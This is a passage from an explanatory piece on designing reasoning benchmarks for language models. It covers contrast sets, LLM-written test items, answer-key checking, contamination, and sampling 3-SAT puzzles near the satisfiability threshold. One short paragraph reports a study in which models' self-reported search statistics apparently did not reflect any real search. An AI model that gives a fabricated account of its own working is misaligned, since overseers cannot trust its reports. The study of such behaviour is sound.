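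The edits are small so that any misleading clues stay in place. In the inference benchmark SNLI, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where the second sentence follows from the first, so a model can guess that it doesn't follow without understanding either sentence. If an editor changes one of these examples so that the second sentence does follow, but leaves "cat" in place, a model that relies on that word will get the answer wrong.

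Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each, and scores fell on all ten. The smallest drop was 4.6 points, on a dataset about whether an argument supports a claim. The largest was 25.7 points, from 79.9 to 54.2, on DROP, which asks questions that require counting and arithmetic over a passage.

The edited examples might have been harder than the originals, so the researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, not including DROP. Nobody answered examples they had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. The largest human drop was on Quoref, where the model lost 15.1 points, so greater difficulty may explain part of the model's drop there.

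Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Edits to sentences for grammatical parsing took about 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues want the people who designed a dataset to do this work before releasing it, and without watching how a model responds, because editors who do may start tailoring their changes to that model's quirks. They also stress that contrast sets can show that a model has not learned a task but cannot confirm that it has, because no editor can cover every possible change.

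The same method works on rule puzzles. The three rules about carrots, steak, apples and grapes cannot all hold if the recipe has carrots and grapes but no steak. If the tester changes "grapes" to "no grapes", a recipe with carrots and apples meets every requirement. The two puzzles have the same number of rules and foods, so a model that relies on those counts will give the same answer to both and get one wrong.

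Gardner and colleagues thought such edits were difficult to automate, because a program that reliably changes the answer usually has to be able to do the task already. For satisfiability problems, a solver can do the task, so a program can change one term at a time and rerun the solver until the answer changes.

### Items written by language models

*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to look for failures that no tester had thought of. The language model wrote 100,000 sentences for each of two tasks, sentiment analysis and toxic language detection. Both it and the smaller models under test then classified the sentences. The researchers kept the 10,000 sentences on which a tested model differed most from the language model, looked for patterns in them, and turned the patterns into templates.

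They found 12 patterns for sentiment and 8 for toxicity. One sentiment model scored 92.4% on a standard benchmark but 10.17% on sentences such as "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." A smaller model always classified "I was blown away by this book" as negative.

The procedure saves people from reading 100,000 sentences, but it only finds disagreements between the two models, so it misses any sentence that both misread in the same way. The language model was 83.0% accurate on the toxicity benchmark, so some disagreements were presumably its own mistakes. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models often misread irony and similes, but could not turn either into a template. They also acknowledge that they may have overlooked other patterns.

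In SynthEval, people still wrote the final templates. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, instead had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, write new versions of DROP and of CondaQA, a set of questions about the implications of negated statements. Instructions written for human workers gave poor results, so the researchers developed new prompts over several rounds. In the later rounds, the model wrote eight questions for each passage, then filtered out the unsuitable ones in further calls.

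After each round, one of the researchers checked 16 questions by hand. The last DROP prompt produced 16 valid questions out of 16, but only 88.7% were valid in a larger sample of 100. This gap is not surprising, because if 88.7% of all questions are valid, there is about a 15% chance (0.887¹⁶) that 16 in a row will be, and trying several prompts makes it more likely that one gets a perfect score by chance. For CondaQA, the final figure was 72.8%.

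The model also edited passages. Researchers generally preferred its edits to human ones because they followed the guidelines more closely. But the tested models found the human versions harder, and they ranked differently on the two versions. Checking only whether the items were valid would not have revealed this. Gill and colleagues therefore advise against using language models to write new benchmarks for now.

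Errors are more common in languages that models know less well. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had three linguists check samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks. The linguists judged fewer than half of the items valid in a benchmark that a language model had written and nobody had corrected. One question was about the parents of a man who did not appear in the accompanying article. Another benchmark, in which people had corrected the model's questions, was much better. Machine-translated benchmarks had the worst results, and one sample of 250 items contained no valid items. A translation that was supposed to be entirely human translated the country Turkey as the Icelandic word for the bird.

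*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports that models get inflated scores on translation tests they wrote, and links this to a lack of variety in the generated text. The inflation was greater when models wrote the source text in a language they handled poorly, because they fell back on a few patterns of their own. It is safer to have an unrelated model write the items, and to compare results on them with results on some human-written items.

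### Checking the answers

For randomly generated rule puzzles, a solver supplies the answers. If it finds a recipe, the tester can easily confirm that the recipe obeys every rule. If it reports that none exists, the tester has no recipe to check, so running a second solver is sensible.

The problem then has to be put into words without changing its answer. In *SATBench*, GPT-4o turns each formula into a story. A variable might become "Alice performs in jazz", and each rule becomes a sentence about the musicians. A language model compares the sentences with the formula, then translates them back into logic, which a solver checks again. The researchers dropped any puzzle that failed either check, and people examined 100 examples.

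The solver check compares only the final answers, so it can miss a mistranslated rule that does not affect whether the puzzle is satisfiable. Wording can also be ambiguous, as in one of the sentences, "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz." The formula allows both to be true, but some readers take "either ... or" to mean exactly one and would therefore solve a different puzzle.

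A more labour-intensive safeguard is to have two teams work separately. Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, did this for ChomskyBench, a set of 115 tasks about strings of symbols and the simple machines that process them. Five researchers spent about 860 person-hours on it. One team wrote the specifications and the programs that generate test cases, while the other independently wrote programs to verify the answers. The teams reviewed every mismatch together and kept a task only when they agreed completely.

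Dong and colleagues say that this guarantees complete mathematical validity, but their own published example is ambiguous. In it, a machine moves along a string to check whether the string is a palindrome, and the task is to count the steps it takes on "abba". For one state, the question has two different instructions for reading an "a", either to move right or to mark the letter and move left. According to a comment in the verification program, context will determine which applies, but there is no explanation of how in the question. Agreement between two programs does not help if the written question leaves out something that both programmers know, so someone who has seen only the question should try to solve a few items by hand.

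Some generated problems have no solution or more than one. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses solvers to find every solution to each problem, discards problems that have none, and accepts any of the solutions when there are several. Without such checks, a tester can mark correct answers wrong or set impossible problems, as at least one published puzzle test has done. In a test of satisfiability, however, "no recipe works" is a legitimate answer, so the tester should keep the unsatisfiable puzzles and tell the model that they may occur.

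Marking can go wrong even when the answer key is correct. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". The researchers looked for suspicious questions by measuring how success on one question correlates with success on others across models. If models that do well elsewhere tend to fail a question that weaker models pass, its answer key may be wrong. They flagged fifty questions this way for experts to review. The method needs results from many models, so it is better suited to repairing an existing test than to checking a new one.

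### Fresh items and leaked ones

Test items on the internet can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then remember the answers. A generator helps because the tester can produce new items for every test. Srivastava and colleagues calculate the risk for tasks with more than 10¹⁵ possible instances. Even if the training data contained 10¹² of them, the chance that a new instance drawn at random would be among them is at most

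10¹² / 10¹⁵ = 1/1,000

This assumes that every instance is equally likely. Small puzzles repeat much sooner. With three foods, there are only eight different rules that mention all three, and only 56 ways to choose five of those rules. The protection also disappears if the tester generates a collection once and publishes it, since a fixed set of generated puzzles can leak like any other.

Newly generated items are not necessarily hard. The satisfiability problems in BeyondBench have between three and eight variables, so a solver has at most 2⁸ = 256 combinations of values to try. A tester can generate a huge number of different puzzles of this size without including one that requires much search.

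Even when an item is new, a model may have practised on the same kind of problem. If the generator is public, a developer can use it to make millions of training puzzles. Srivastava and colleagues do not regard this as cheating, because a model that learns a general strategy from similar problems has learned what they want to measure. But the model may have learned something narrower, as T5 did when it solved new puzzles of the sizes it had practised on but did poorly on larger ones. To tell a general method from a narrow one, the tester has to change the size and structure of the puzzles as well as the random numbers that produce them.

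## Sampling the hardest instances: a worked case with logical rules

For tests of rule reasoning, Richardson and Sabharwal ask whether the test's language can express hard problems and, if so, whether the sampling method finds them. A test made only of two-term rules cannot express hard problems, so no generator can produce them. A test with richer rules can still miss them, because most puzzles that can be written in a rich language are easy.

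RuleTaker failed in the second way. Its rules can have two conditions and a conclusion, each with or without "not", so a tester could write any 3-SAT problem in them. But when Richardson and Sabharwal ran its puzzles through the Z3 solver, the median puzzle produced no conflicts, which are points where the solver reaches a contradiction and has to go back.

Richardson and Sabharwal warn that ad hoc sampling can leave out difficult cases, which inflates scores dramatically and can also make the trained models generalise worse. They base this on earlier work by Shin and colleagues (2019) on synthetic data for models that write programs, and by Wu and colleagues (2021) on connecting words with the things they refer to.

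### How hard a piece of English can be

A fragment of English is a set of sentence patterns with agreed meanings, and logicians can measure how hard satisfiability is for a given fragment. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025) compares five fragments. The table shows what each one introduces, with an example.

| What is new | Example | Complexity of satisfiability |
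|---|---|---|
| "Every", "some" and "no" | No artist is a beekeeper | NLogSpace-complete |
| Relative clauses | Every artist who is not a musician is a writer | NP-complete |
| Transitive verbs | Every carpenter admires some writer | ExpTime-complete |
| Verbs inside relative clauses | Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician | ExpTime-complete |
| Pronouns that refer back | Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him | NExpTime-complete |

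In the simplest fragment, a contradiction always comes from a chain of statements. Suppose some artist is a beekeeper, every beekeeper is a carpenter, and no carpenter is an artist. The beekeeping artist must be a carpenter and therefore cannot be an artist. A program can find such chains quickly and with very little memory, which is roughly what NLogSpace means.

A relative clause adds a third term. "Every artist who is not a musician is a writer" means that each person is not an artist, or is a musician, or is a writer. This is a 3-SAT clause, so the fragment is as hard as 3-SAT.

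Verbs make the problem harder because they relate people to one another. If every carpenter admires some writer, there has to be a writer for each carpenter to admire, and other sentences may require that writer to admire somebody else. The solver then has to build a population, which may have to be very large, instead of filling in a fixed list of yes-or-no answers. Mathematicians have proved that the worst-case solving time grows exponentially for ExpTime-complete problems, but they only suspect this for NP-complete ones. NExpTime-complete problems are at least as hard as ExpTime-complete ones, and probably harder.

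These classes describe how the difficulty of the worst cases grows as puzzles get longer. A tester can infer little from them about the difficulty of a typical 15-sentence puzzle, which depends on the generator.

### The random 3-SAT generator

The standard generator for 3-SAT is simple. To make a food puzzle with it, a program follows these steps:

1. Choose the number of foods, *n*, and the number of rules, *m*.
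2. For each rule, pick three different foods at random.
3. Toss a fair coin for each of the three to decide whether it gets a "not".
4. Turn the resulting clause into an English sentence.
5. When there are *m* rules, run a solver to find out whether any recipe obeys them all.

If step 2 picks carrots, steak and apples, and the coin flips put a "not" on carrots only, the result is the familiar rule "If carrot and not steak then apples". With 12 foods, there are 220 ways to pick three and eight possible outcomes of the coin flips, so the generator chooses from 1,760 possible rules.

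The most important setting is the ratio of rules to foods, *m*/*n*. Each random rule excludes one eighth of the recipes, as in the earlier calculation for 10 foods, so the average number of recipes that work is

2^*n* × (7/8)^*m*

which gives the following figures for 12 foods.

| Rules per food | Rules | Average number of working recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 166 |
| 4.25 | 51 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 96 | 0.01 |

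Every satisfiable puzzle has at least one working recipe, so the share of satisfiable puzzles cannot exceed the average number of working recipes per puzzle. With 96 rules that average is about 0.011, so at most about 1.1% of the puzzles are satisfiable. A model that always answered "unsatisfiable", without reading the rules, would be right at least 98% of the time. With 24 rules, a model could do almost as well by always answering "satisfiable".

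The average number of solutions is not the probability that a puzzle is satisfiable, though. Suppose nine puzzles out of ten have no solution and the tenth has 45. The average is 4.5, but only 10% of the puzzles are satisfiable. Random puzzles are somewhat like this because their solutions come in groups. If the choices for nine of the 12 foods already satisfy every rule, the other three can each be in or out, which gives eight solutions.

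In large puzzles, the average number of solutions stays above one until the ratio of rules to foods reaches about 5.19, but nearly all puzzles are already unsatisfiable at 4.3. With 1,000 foods and 4,500 rules, almost every puzzle has no solution, yet the average is about 10⁴⁰ because a few puzzles have an enormous number of solutions.

### The critical region

As the ratio increases, the share of satisfiable puzzles falls from near 100% to near zero. The drop gets steeper as the puzzles get larger. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) describes Friedgut's earlier theorem that the ratios at which 90% and 10% of formulas are satisfiable come arbitrarily close together as the number of variables grows.

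Friedgut's theorem left open whether the drop settles at one fixed ratio. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026) report in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* that Carenini recently proved it does. They also prove that the ratio for 3-SAT is at most 4.26678. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026) explains OpenAI's proof of the same conjecture. Methods from physics had predicted a value near 4.267 more than twenty years earlier, and testers relied on that figure long before the proofs.

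Solvers need the most search near this threshold. Zhang and colleagues counted the choices MiniSat made on random formulas with 75 variables. The median was low at small ratios, rose to a peak near 4.26 and then fell. Researchers call this the easy-hard-easy pattern.

With few rules, most choices lead to a solution, so the solver rarely has to go back. With many, a wrong choice soon breaks a rule, and the solver can abandon a whole group of recipes after setting only a few foods. In between, the rules are loose enough that a wrong choice can go undetected for many steps, but tight enough that it usually fails.

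Puzzles sampled from this critical region, where about half are satisfiable, therefore need more search, and the number of rules no longer reveals whether they are satisfiable. But sampling there produces hard puzzles only if the language can express them. Random 2-SAT, for example, also has a threshold, at one clause per variable, but programs solve 2-SAT quickly at every ratio of clauses to variables.

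### Finding the half-way point

The figure of 4.27 applies to very large puzzles, and the half-way point for small ones can be far from it. With three foods, each three-term rule excludes exactly one of the eight recipes, so the puzzle becomes unsatisfiable only when all eight possible rules have appeared. If the generator may repeat rules, the chance of this is 48% after 19 rules and 53% after 20, which puts the half-way point at about 6.5 rules per food. At 4.27, a large majority of three-food puzzles would be satisfiable.

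For 12 foods, the simplest way to find the halfway point is to generate 1,000 puzzles for each number of rules from 40 to 80, run a solver on all of them, and see where the satisfiable share passes 50%. With 1,000 puzzles, the measured share will usually be within about three percentage points of the true one. Richardson and Sabharwal took most of their puzzles from settings where between 40% and 60% were satisfiable, and Madusanka and colleagues used 35% to 65%.

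The half-way point also moves when the generator changes. Kambhampati and Liu (2013), in *Phase Transition and Network Structure in Realistic SAT Problems*, made some variables appear in many more clauses than others, as often happens in practical problems. In another version, they divided the variables into groups whose members tended to appear together. In both cases, the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable came at lower ratios. A tester who mentions salt in half the rules to make the recipes more realistic therefore has to measure the half-way point again.

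Verbs add a second ratio. Madusanka and colleagues had to vary both the number of sentences per noun and the number of sentences per verb, so their critical region is a two-dimensional area instead of a range of values for one ratio. They found it by sampling as well.

*Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) describes two current benchmarks that use the threshold differently. For 3-SAT, RandCSPBench covers 21 ratios from 3.0 to 5.0 at each of five sizes, from 16 to 256 variables. G4SATBench sets the number of clauses at an estimate of the critical value, for formulas with 10 to 300 variables. Testing a range of ratios shows whether accuracy dips in the middle, and such a dip is evidence that a model depends on easy cues. Putting every formula near the threshold measures accuracy on hard formulas more precisely for the same number of questions.

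Neither method guarantees that each puzzle is hard. Madusanka and colleagues noticed that their theorem prover took much longer on puzzles from the critical region, but they think some of these were probably still trivial. Difficulty also depends on size. Richardson and Sabharwal point out that their puzzles are far easier than those in solver competitions, and 12 foods allow only 4,096 recipes, which a computer can check instantly.

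### What hard sampling did to models of 2021

Richardson and Sabharwal built three sets of puzzles and compared them with RuleTaker by counting Z3's conflicts.

| Set | Puzzles | Variables | Median conflicts | Average conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | 130,000 | not given | 0 | 0.0 |
| Food rules | 187,000 | 5 to 12 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Rules about people's jobs | 219,000 | 16 to 70 | 6 | 7.6 |
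| Large food rules, for testing only | 17,000 | 20 to 50 | 13 | 22.0 |

They also made a harder version of RuleTaker itself. RuleTaker contains simple facts and two-term rules, which the standard 3-SAT generator never produces, so they let the generator pick the same variable more than once in a clause. A clause that contains "the lion is red" three times is equivalent to the fact that the lion is red, and one that contains a term twice is a two-term rule. The new puzzles were about the same size as the originals, with five to seven variables.

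After training on ordinary RuleTaker puzzles, T5 scored 97.5% on the standard test and 57.7% on the hard version. RoBERTa, trained the same way, scored 98.7% and 59.6%. Always giving the most common answer would score 43% on the standard test and 50% on the hard version. Both models therefore beat that strategy by less than ten points on the hard version, although its puzzles are only slightly harder for a solver.

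T5's score may have dropped because it had been trained only on standard puzzles, not because it was incapable of solving hard ones. To find out how much the training puzzles mattered, Richardson and Sabharwal trained T5 on three samples of puzzles with ten foods. The "biased" sample came from the easy extremes, where almost every puzzle has the same answer. The "naive" sample came from random points in a wide range of ratios, and the "hard" sample came from the critical region. They tested all three models on puzzles with five to ten foods.

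| T5's training sample | Accuracy on easy puzzles | Accuracy on hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 88.4% | 77.1% |
| Naive | 89.7% | 78.7% |
| Hard | 92.4% | 86.4% |

The naive sample was hardly better than the biased one. This makes sense if most puzzles in a wide range are easy, since a tester who samples from the whole range will unintentionally get mostly easy ones. Training on the hard sample instead of the biased one improved results by 4 points even on easy test puzzles, and by more than 9 points on hard ones. An experimenter who tested only on easy puzzles might therefore have thought the training sample unimportant.

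With enough training on hard puzzles, both models did well on puzzles of familiar sizes. T5 averaged 93.4% on puzzles with 5 to 12 foods, and RoBERTa averaged 89.5%. On the puzzles about jobs, T5 reached 94.7% and RoBERTa 95.2%, and both were still above 90% at 60 to 70 variables.

The number of variables makes that last result look more impressive than it is. The rules about jobs came from random formulas with only five to eight variables, and a puzzle reaches 70 variables only because the same few rules apply to each person in it. Richardson and Sabharwal suggest that the models learned something about this symmetry. A tester who reports only the number of variables would make these puzzles look much harder than the 12-food ones, although T5 did better on them.

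Larger food puzzles better tested whether the models had learned a general method. The next table gives the results for T5 after training on all sizes from 5 to 12.

| Foods | Accuracy on easy puzzles | Accuracy on hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| 8 | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| 12 | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| 20 | 86.5% | 80.7% |
| 30 | 84.9% | 72.7% |
| 40 | 69.8% | 61.4% |
| 50 | 59.1% | 51.8% |

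At 30 foods, T5 still solved 84.9% of the easy puzzles, but its accuracy on the hard ones was 12 points lower. A tester who used only the easy puzzles could have concluded that T5 did well on puzzles more than twice as large as any it was trained on.

At 12 foods, T5 did better on the hard puzzles than on the easy ones, possibly because most of its training puzzles came from the critical region and the easy ones were less familiar. "Easy" here describes where a puzzle lies on the curve, and an easy puzzle may still be difficult for a model for other reasons.

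The range of sizes in training also made a large difference. After training only on five-food puzzles, T5 answered 95.9% of hard puzzles of that size correctly, but only 67.4% of hard 12-food puzzles. Richardson and Sabharwal conclude that models of this kind were still far from learning the algorithms that reliable deduction requires. The results support this for T5 and RoBERTa, which are small by today's standards and had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

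### Five fragments of English

Madusanka and colleagues asked whether the complexity of the language affects models as well as solvers. For each of the five fragments, they generated 120,000 training puzzles and 10,000 test puzzles from the critical region, and used Z3 as the oracle. They trained T5 and a newer model, DeBERTa-v3, on each fragment separately, and also trained T5 on all five together, with the same 120,000 puzzles from each.

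| What is new in the fragment | T5, trained on it alone | DeBERTa-v3, trained on it alone | T5, trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every", "some" and "no" | 88.3% | 89.0% | 86.7% |
| Relative clauses | 80.7% | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Transitive verbs | 79.5% | 77.2% | 83.7% |
| Verbs inside relative clauses | 75.1% | 75.2% | 83.3% |
| Pronouns that refer back | 70.1% | 70.9% | 82.2% |

When the models trained on one fragment at a time, accuracy fell as the language became more complex. Length may explain the first drop, since the average puzzle grew from 83 to 129 words when relative clauses were added. It cannot explain the later drops, because the three fragments with verbs had shorter puzzles on average. Complexity class alone cannot explain them either, because T5 scored 4.4 points lower on the ExpTime-complete fragment with more complicated sentences than on the other ExpTime-complete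 fragment. Madusanka and colleagues think that the grammar itself affects how well models that learned from ordinary text perform.

Training on all five fragments reduced the difference between the simplest and most complex fragments from 18.2 points to 4.5. T5 had no additional examples with pronouns, yet its accuracy on them rose by 12 points. Madusanka and colleagues suggest that simple sentences decide the answer even in many complex puzzles, and admit that this raises doubts about how difficult their puzzles were.

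Those doubts matter for anyone who uses complexity theory to choose a test. An NExpTime-complete language contains some extremely hard problems, but a random puzzle with eight nouns and eight verbs may not be one of them. Its contradiction may come from three sentences without pronouns. Sampling from the critical region stops a model from guessing the answer from the number of sentences, but it does not ensure that the most complex sentences affect the answer. A tester could check this by deleting those sentences and seeing whether the solver's result changes.

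As in the earlier study, accuracy fell on larger puzzles. T5 had trained on puzzles with 6 to 16 nouns and verbs in total. On puzzles with 20 or more, it scored 71.3% on the simplest fragment and 58.0% on the most complex.

Madusanka and colleagues also tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, chatbots that had no special training on the task. Each answered 1,200 small puzzles from every fragment. GPT-4 did best and was the only one to score reasonably above guessing. The complexity of the fragment affected the chatbots much less than the specially trained models, but using more nouns and verbs lowered the scores of both GPT models.

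LLaMA-2 often wrote something other than "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". When the researchers gave it a worked example and asked for "True" or "False" instead, it followed the format but did no better than chance. The three models first appeared in 2022 and 2023, and the researchers asked them for a verdict without any working, so the results probably underestimate what even these models could do.

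### Language models that write out their reasoning

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) turned random 3-SAT formulas into a problem about ordering food for a group. Each person likes or dislikes each of three dishes, and is satisfied if the order includes one they like or leaves out one they dislike. The model had to reason step by step and produce an order that satisfied everyone, or return two empty lists if no such order existed.

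The formulas had at most ten variables, with ratios from 1 to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were accurate at both ends of the range, but their accuracy dropped to about 10% in the hard region. DeepSeek R1, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, was more accurate in the hard region than the other models were in the easy ones.

A score of 10% means something different here than in a yes-or-no test, because a model can rarely name a working order by luck. In the 12-food example, a random recipe works about 4% of the time with 24 rules and 0.1% with 51. But a program that always returned empty lists would get about half the formulas right at the half-way point. The four weaker models must therefore have offered an order in many cases where none worked.

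Hazra and colleagues also looked at the share of all possible orders that would work. The weaker models did better when this share was high, as one would expect if they were partly guessing. R1 did about equally well whatever the share. It was almost perfect on 2-SAT and Horn-SAT, two types of satisfiability problem that programs can solve quickly.

R1's written reasoning looked much like a solver's search. It set a variable, followed the consequences, and went back to try the other value when it reached a contradiction. Unlike a solver, it once considered only 47 of 48 clauses, and it sometimes stopped before trying every possibility. GPT-4o made a series of choices and did not go back. R1's search was less orderly on the food version than on the bare formulas, so part of R1's difficulty came from the wording.

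Hazra and colleagues conclude that R1 shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning. Its steady accuracy is better evidence for this than its written search, because they examined only selected examples of the search. Their hard region is also rather wide. It includes every ratio at which some formulas are satisfiable and others are not, so a formula near its edge may have a 95% chance of being satisfiable. With ten variables, there are also only 1,024 combinations to try.

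The history of this study shows the risk of drawing general conclusions. In an earlier version, *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), the main model was GPT-4 Turbo, which also scored about 10% in the hard region. Hazra and colleagues concluded that language models were incapable of true reasoning. A year later, the same kind of test gave a very different result for R1.

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5, on larger formulas. They generated 320 random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. At a ratio of 3.5, most models were highly accurate, and many were at or near 100%. At 5.0 and above, where almost no formula is satisfiable, the accuracy of most models fell towards zero because they kept answering "satisfiable" at every ratio.

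GPT-5 and o1 were the clear exceptions. GPT-5 called fewer formulas satisfiable as the ratio rose, as it should, but the decline was later and more gradual than the true one. A tester who had stopped at a ratio of 3.5 would have ranked several weaker models above o1, which answered "unsatisfiable" more often.

The researchers also asked each model to report how many choices it had made and how often it had backtracked. Unlike MiniSat's counts, these numbers did not peak near the threshold. Zhang and colleagues think the models generated them as text without doing any real search. A tester should not use such reports to measure how hard a puzzle was for a model.

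A second experiment kept only unsatisfiable formulas with ratios between 3.5 and 4.0, where most random formulas are satisfiable. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew from 5 to 140 variables, with sharp drops from 25 variables onwards. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than the general-purpose models, but their accuracy also declined. On 2-SAT, by contrast, GPT-5 performed strongly up to 50 variables, the largest size in that comparison. Difficulty therefore depended on the logical language for GPT-5 as well as for solvers.

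Other models also tend to answer "satisfiable". *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave that answer for 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas. Balancing satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas limits how much a model can gain from this habit, and scoring related formulas in pairs limits it further.

A benchmark can also label puzzles hard without sampling them from the critical region. On the puzzles that *SATBench* classes as hard, o4-mini scored 78.0% and the average for all the models was 53.3%, where guessing would give 50%. But SATBench's puzzles have on average fewer clauses than variables, a ratio far below the 3-SAT threshold, so their difficulty must come largely from other things, such as the long stories. The scores therefore don't show how well models would do in the critical region.

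GPT-5 is the newest model that Zhang and colleagues tested, so these scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (2026) credits ChatGPT Astra with an argument that locates the threshold for every clause length from three up. Proving a theorem about random formulas is a different task from working through one by hand, so we can't infer from this result how Astra would score on a formula with 75 variables. To find out, a tester would have to generate new formulas of several sizes near the threshold and test Astra on them.

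Even then, the formulas that are hardest for a solver may not be the ones a model gets wrong, since *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* finds that solver effort does not predict models' errors.

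## Checking that the items are hard for the model, and keeping them hard

Testers who sample from the critical region usually assume that formulas a solver finds hard will also be hard for a model. They cannot confirm this from scores on random formulas, because near the threshold the solver has to search more and the ratio of clauses to variables also becomes a worse guide to the answer. A model that guessed from the ratio without searching would therefore also do worst there. To separate the two explanations, testers need formulas that have about the same ratio but take very different amounts of search.

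### Solver-hard and model-hard

In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Lucky Verma built such formulas from networks, which we can picture as road maps. Each road is open or closed, and each junction has a rule that either requires the number of open roads meeting there to be odd or requires it to be even. Each open road is counted at two junctions, so the counts at all the junctions add up to an even number. The rules therefore cannot all hold if an odd number of junctions require an odd count. Every map in the experiment met this condition, so every formula was unsatisfiable.

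Anyone who notices the argument about totals can answer at once. The solvers in the study try combinations of open and closed roads until they have ruled out every possibility, and the shape of the map determines how long this takes. One family of formulas came from ladders, two rows of junctions joined by rungs, which a solver can work through from one end to the other. The other came from expanders, maps so well connected that a solver cannot deal with one part at a time. Mathematicians have proved that the shortest refutation of the kind these solvers produce grows exponentially with the size of the map for expanders, but much more slowly for ladders.

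The expander formulas have 2.67 clauses per variable, and the ladder formulas have nearly as many. The table shows the median number of conflicts for a solver called Glucose.

| Variables (approximate) | Ladder | Expander |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 28.5 |
| 24 | 33 | 113 |
| 36 | 59 | 550 |
| 48 | 84 | 2,551 |
| 60 | 117 | 5,550 |

At about 60 variables, the average number of conflicts was 51 times higher for expander formulas. These formulas were also harder for five other solvers, by factors of 32 to 227 at that size.

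Verma then gave three language models 60 formulas from each family, along with random formulas, and asked only whether each one was satisfiable. If solver effort predicted the models' errors, all three should have done better on the ladders.

| Formulas | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expander | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder minus expander | +20 points | −32 points | +17 points |
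| Random, unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random, satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Two models did better on the ladders and one did much worse. Across all three, the difference was 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. Of the unsatisfiable formulas, the random ones, with about six clauses per variable, were the easiest for the solver Glucose, but every model did badly on them. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, the models were right slightly more often on those that needed more work to solve with Glucose.

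Every ladder and expander formula is unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy on them is how often it answered "unsatisfiable", and a model that always gave that answer would score 100% on both. The gaps in accuracy may therefore reflect which formulas prompt a model to answer "unsatisfiable" more than its ability to work out the answer. Verma acknowledges that a correct verdict may be a lucky guess. Mistral's 38% on the satisfiable formulas is also misleading, because the model gave no usable verdict on 58% of them.

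A second experiment used the pigeonhole problem, which asks whether every pigeon can have its own hole when there is one fewer hole than pigeons. The answer is obviously no, but solvers need an enormous number of steps to prove it. Llama 3.3 got all five original formulas right. When Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, its accuracy fell to 6.7%, although these changes affected neither the answer nor the length of the shortest proof. Llama 4 got all five originals wrong and improved on only one after the changes.

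Llama 3.3 may have recognised the well-known pigeonhole formulas in their usual form. To test this, Verma wrote satisfiable formulas that resembled them. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 18.8% of these unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. For Llama 4, the difference was only about two percentage points. Recognition therefore probably explains some of Llama 3.3's success, but not the models' errors in general.

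A model might also work longer on a hard formula without getting a better result. Verma checked this with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, by counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its output. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it wrote a median of 8,385 on expanders and 9,998 on ladders. On larger formulas with twice the limit, it wrote more on expanders than on ladders, but the difference could be due to chance. It wrote most on the random unsatisfiable formulas, where every usable answer reached the 16,384-token limit.

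The study has important limits. The 51-fold difference in solver effort was measured on formulas with about 60 variables, but the three models were tested on formulas with 12 to 30. At 12 to 24 variables, the solver's average effort differed by a factor of less than four, so a weak link between solver effort and model errors might not have shown up. The three models came from only two companies, and none was a reasoning model. A fourth, gpt-oss-120b, gave no usable verdict on 78% of the formulas, and Verma excluded it from the main results. Ladders also differ visibly from expanders, because a ladder's four corners produce some two-term clauses. The results refute the assumption that formulas that are hard for a solver are always hard for a model, but tests with larger formulas or stronger models might still show some connection.

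Much of the case for sampling from the critical region still holds. The random formulas in the study had ratios of about 3 and 6, on either side of the threshold, so the study doesn't contradict the earlier finding that many models do badly near it. Sampling near the threshold still stops a model from guessing the answer from the ratio, and a claim that a model uses a general method still covers formulas that are hard for solvers. But a tester cannot assume that the formulas that cause a solver the most conflicts will be the hardest for a model, or that a model fails on them because it cannot search far enough. The tester has to run models on the formulas and look at the errors.

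### Setting difficulty by a model's errors

Some testers define difficulty by how often a model makes errors. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) present 15 types of generated puzzle in English and Korean, with three levels of difficulty. Using Gemini 3 Flash as the reference model, they adjusted each generator until the model's accuracy on 100 puzzles was within 10 points of 75% for easy, 50% for medium and 25% for hard.

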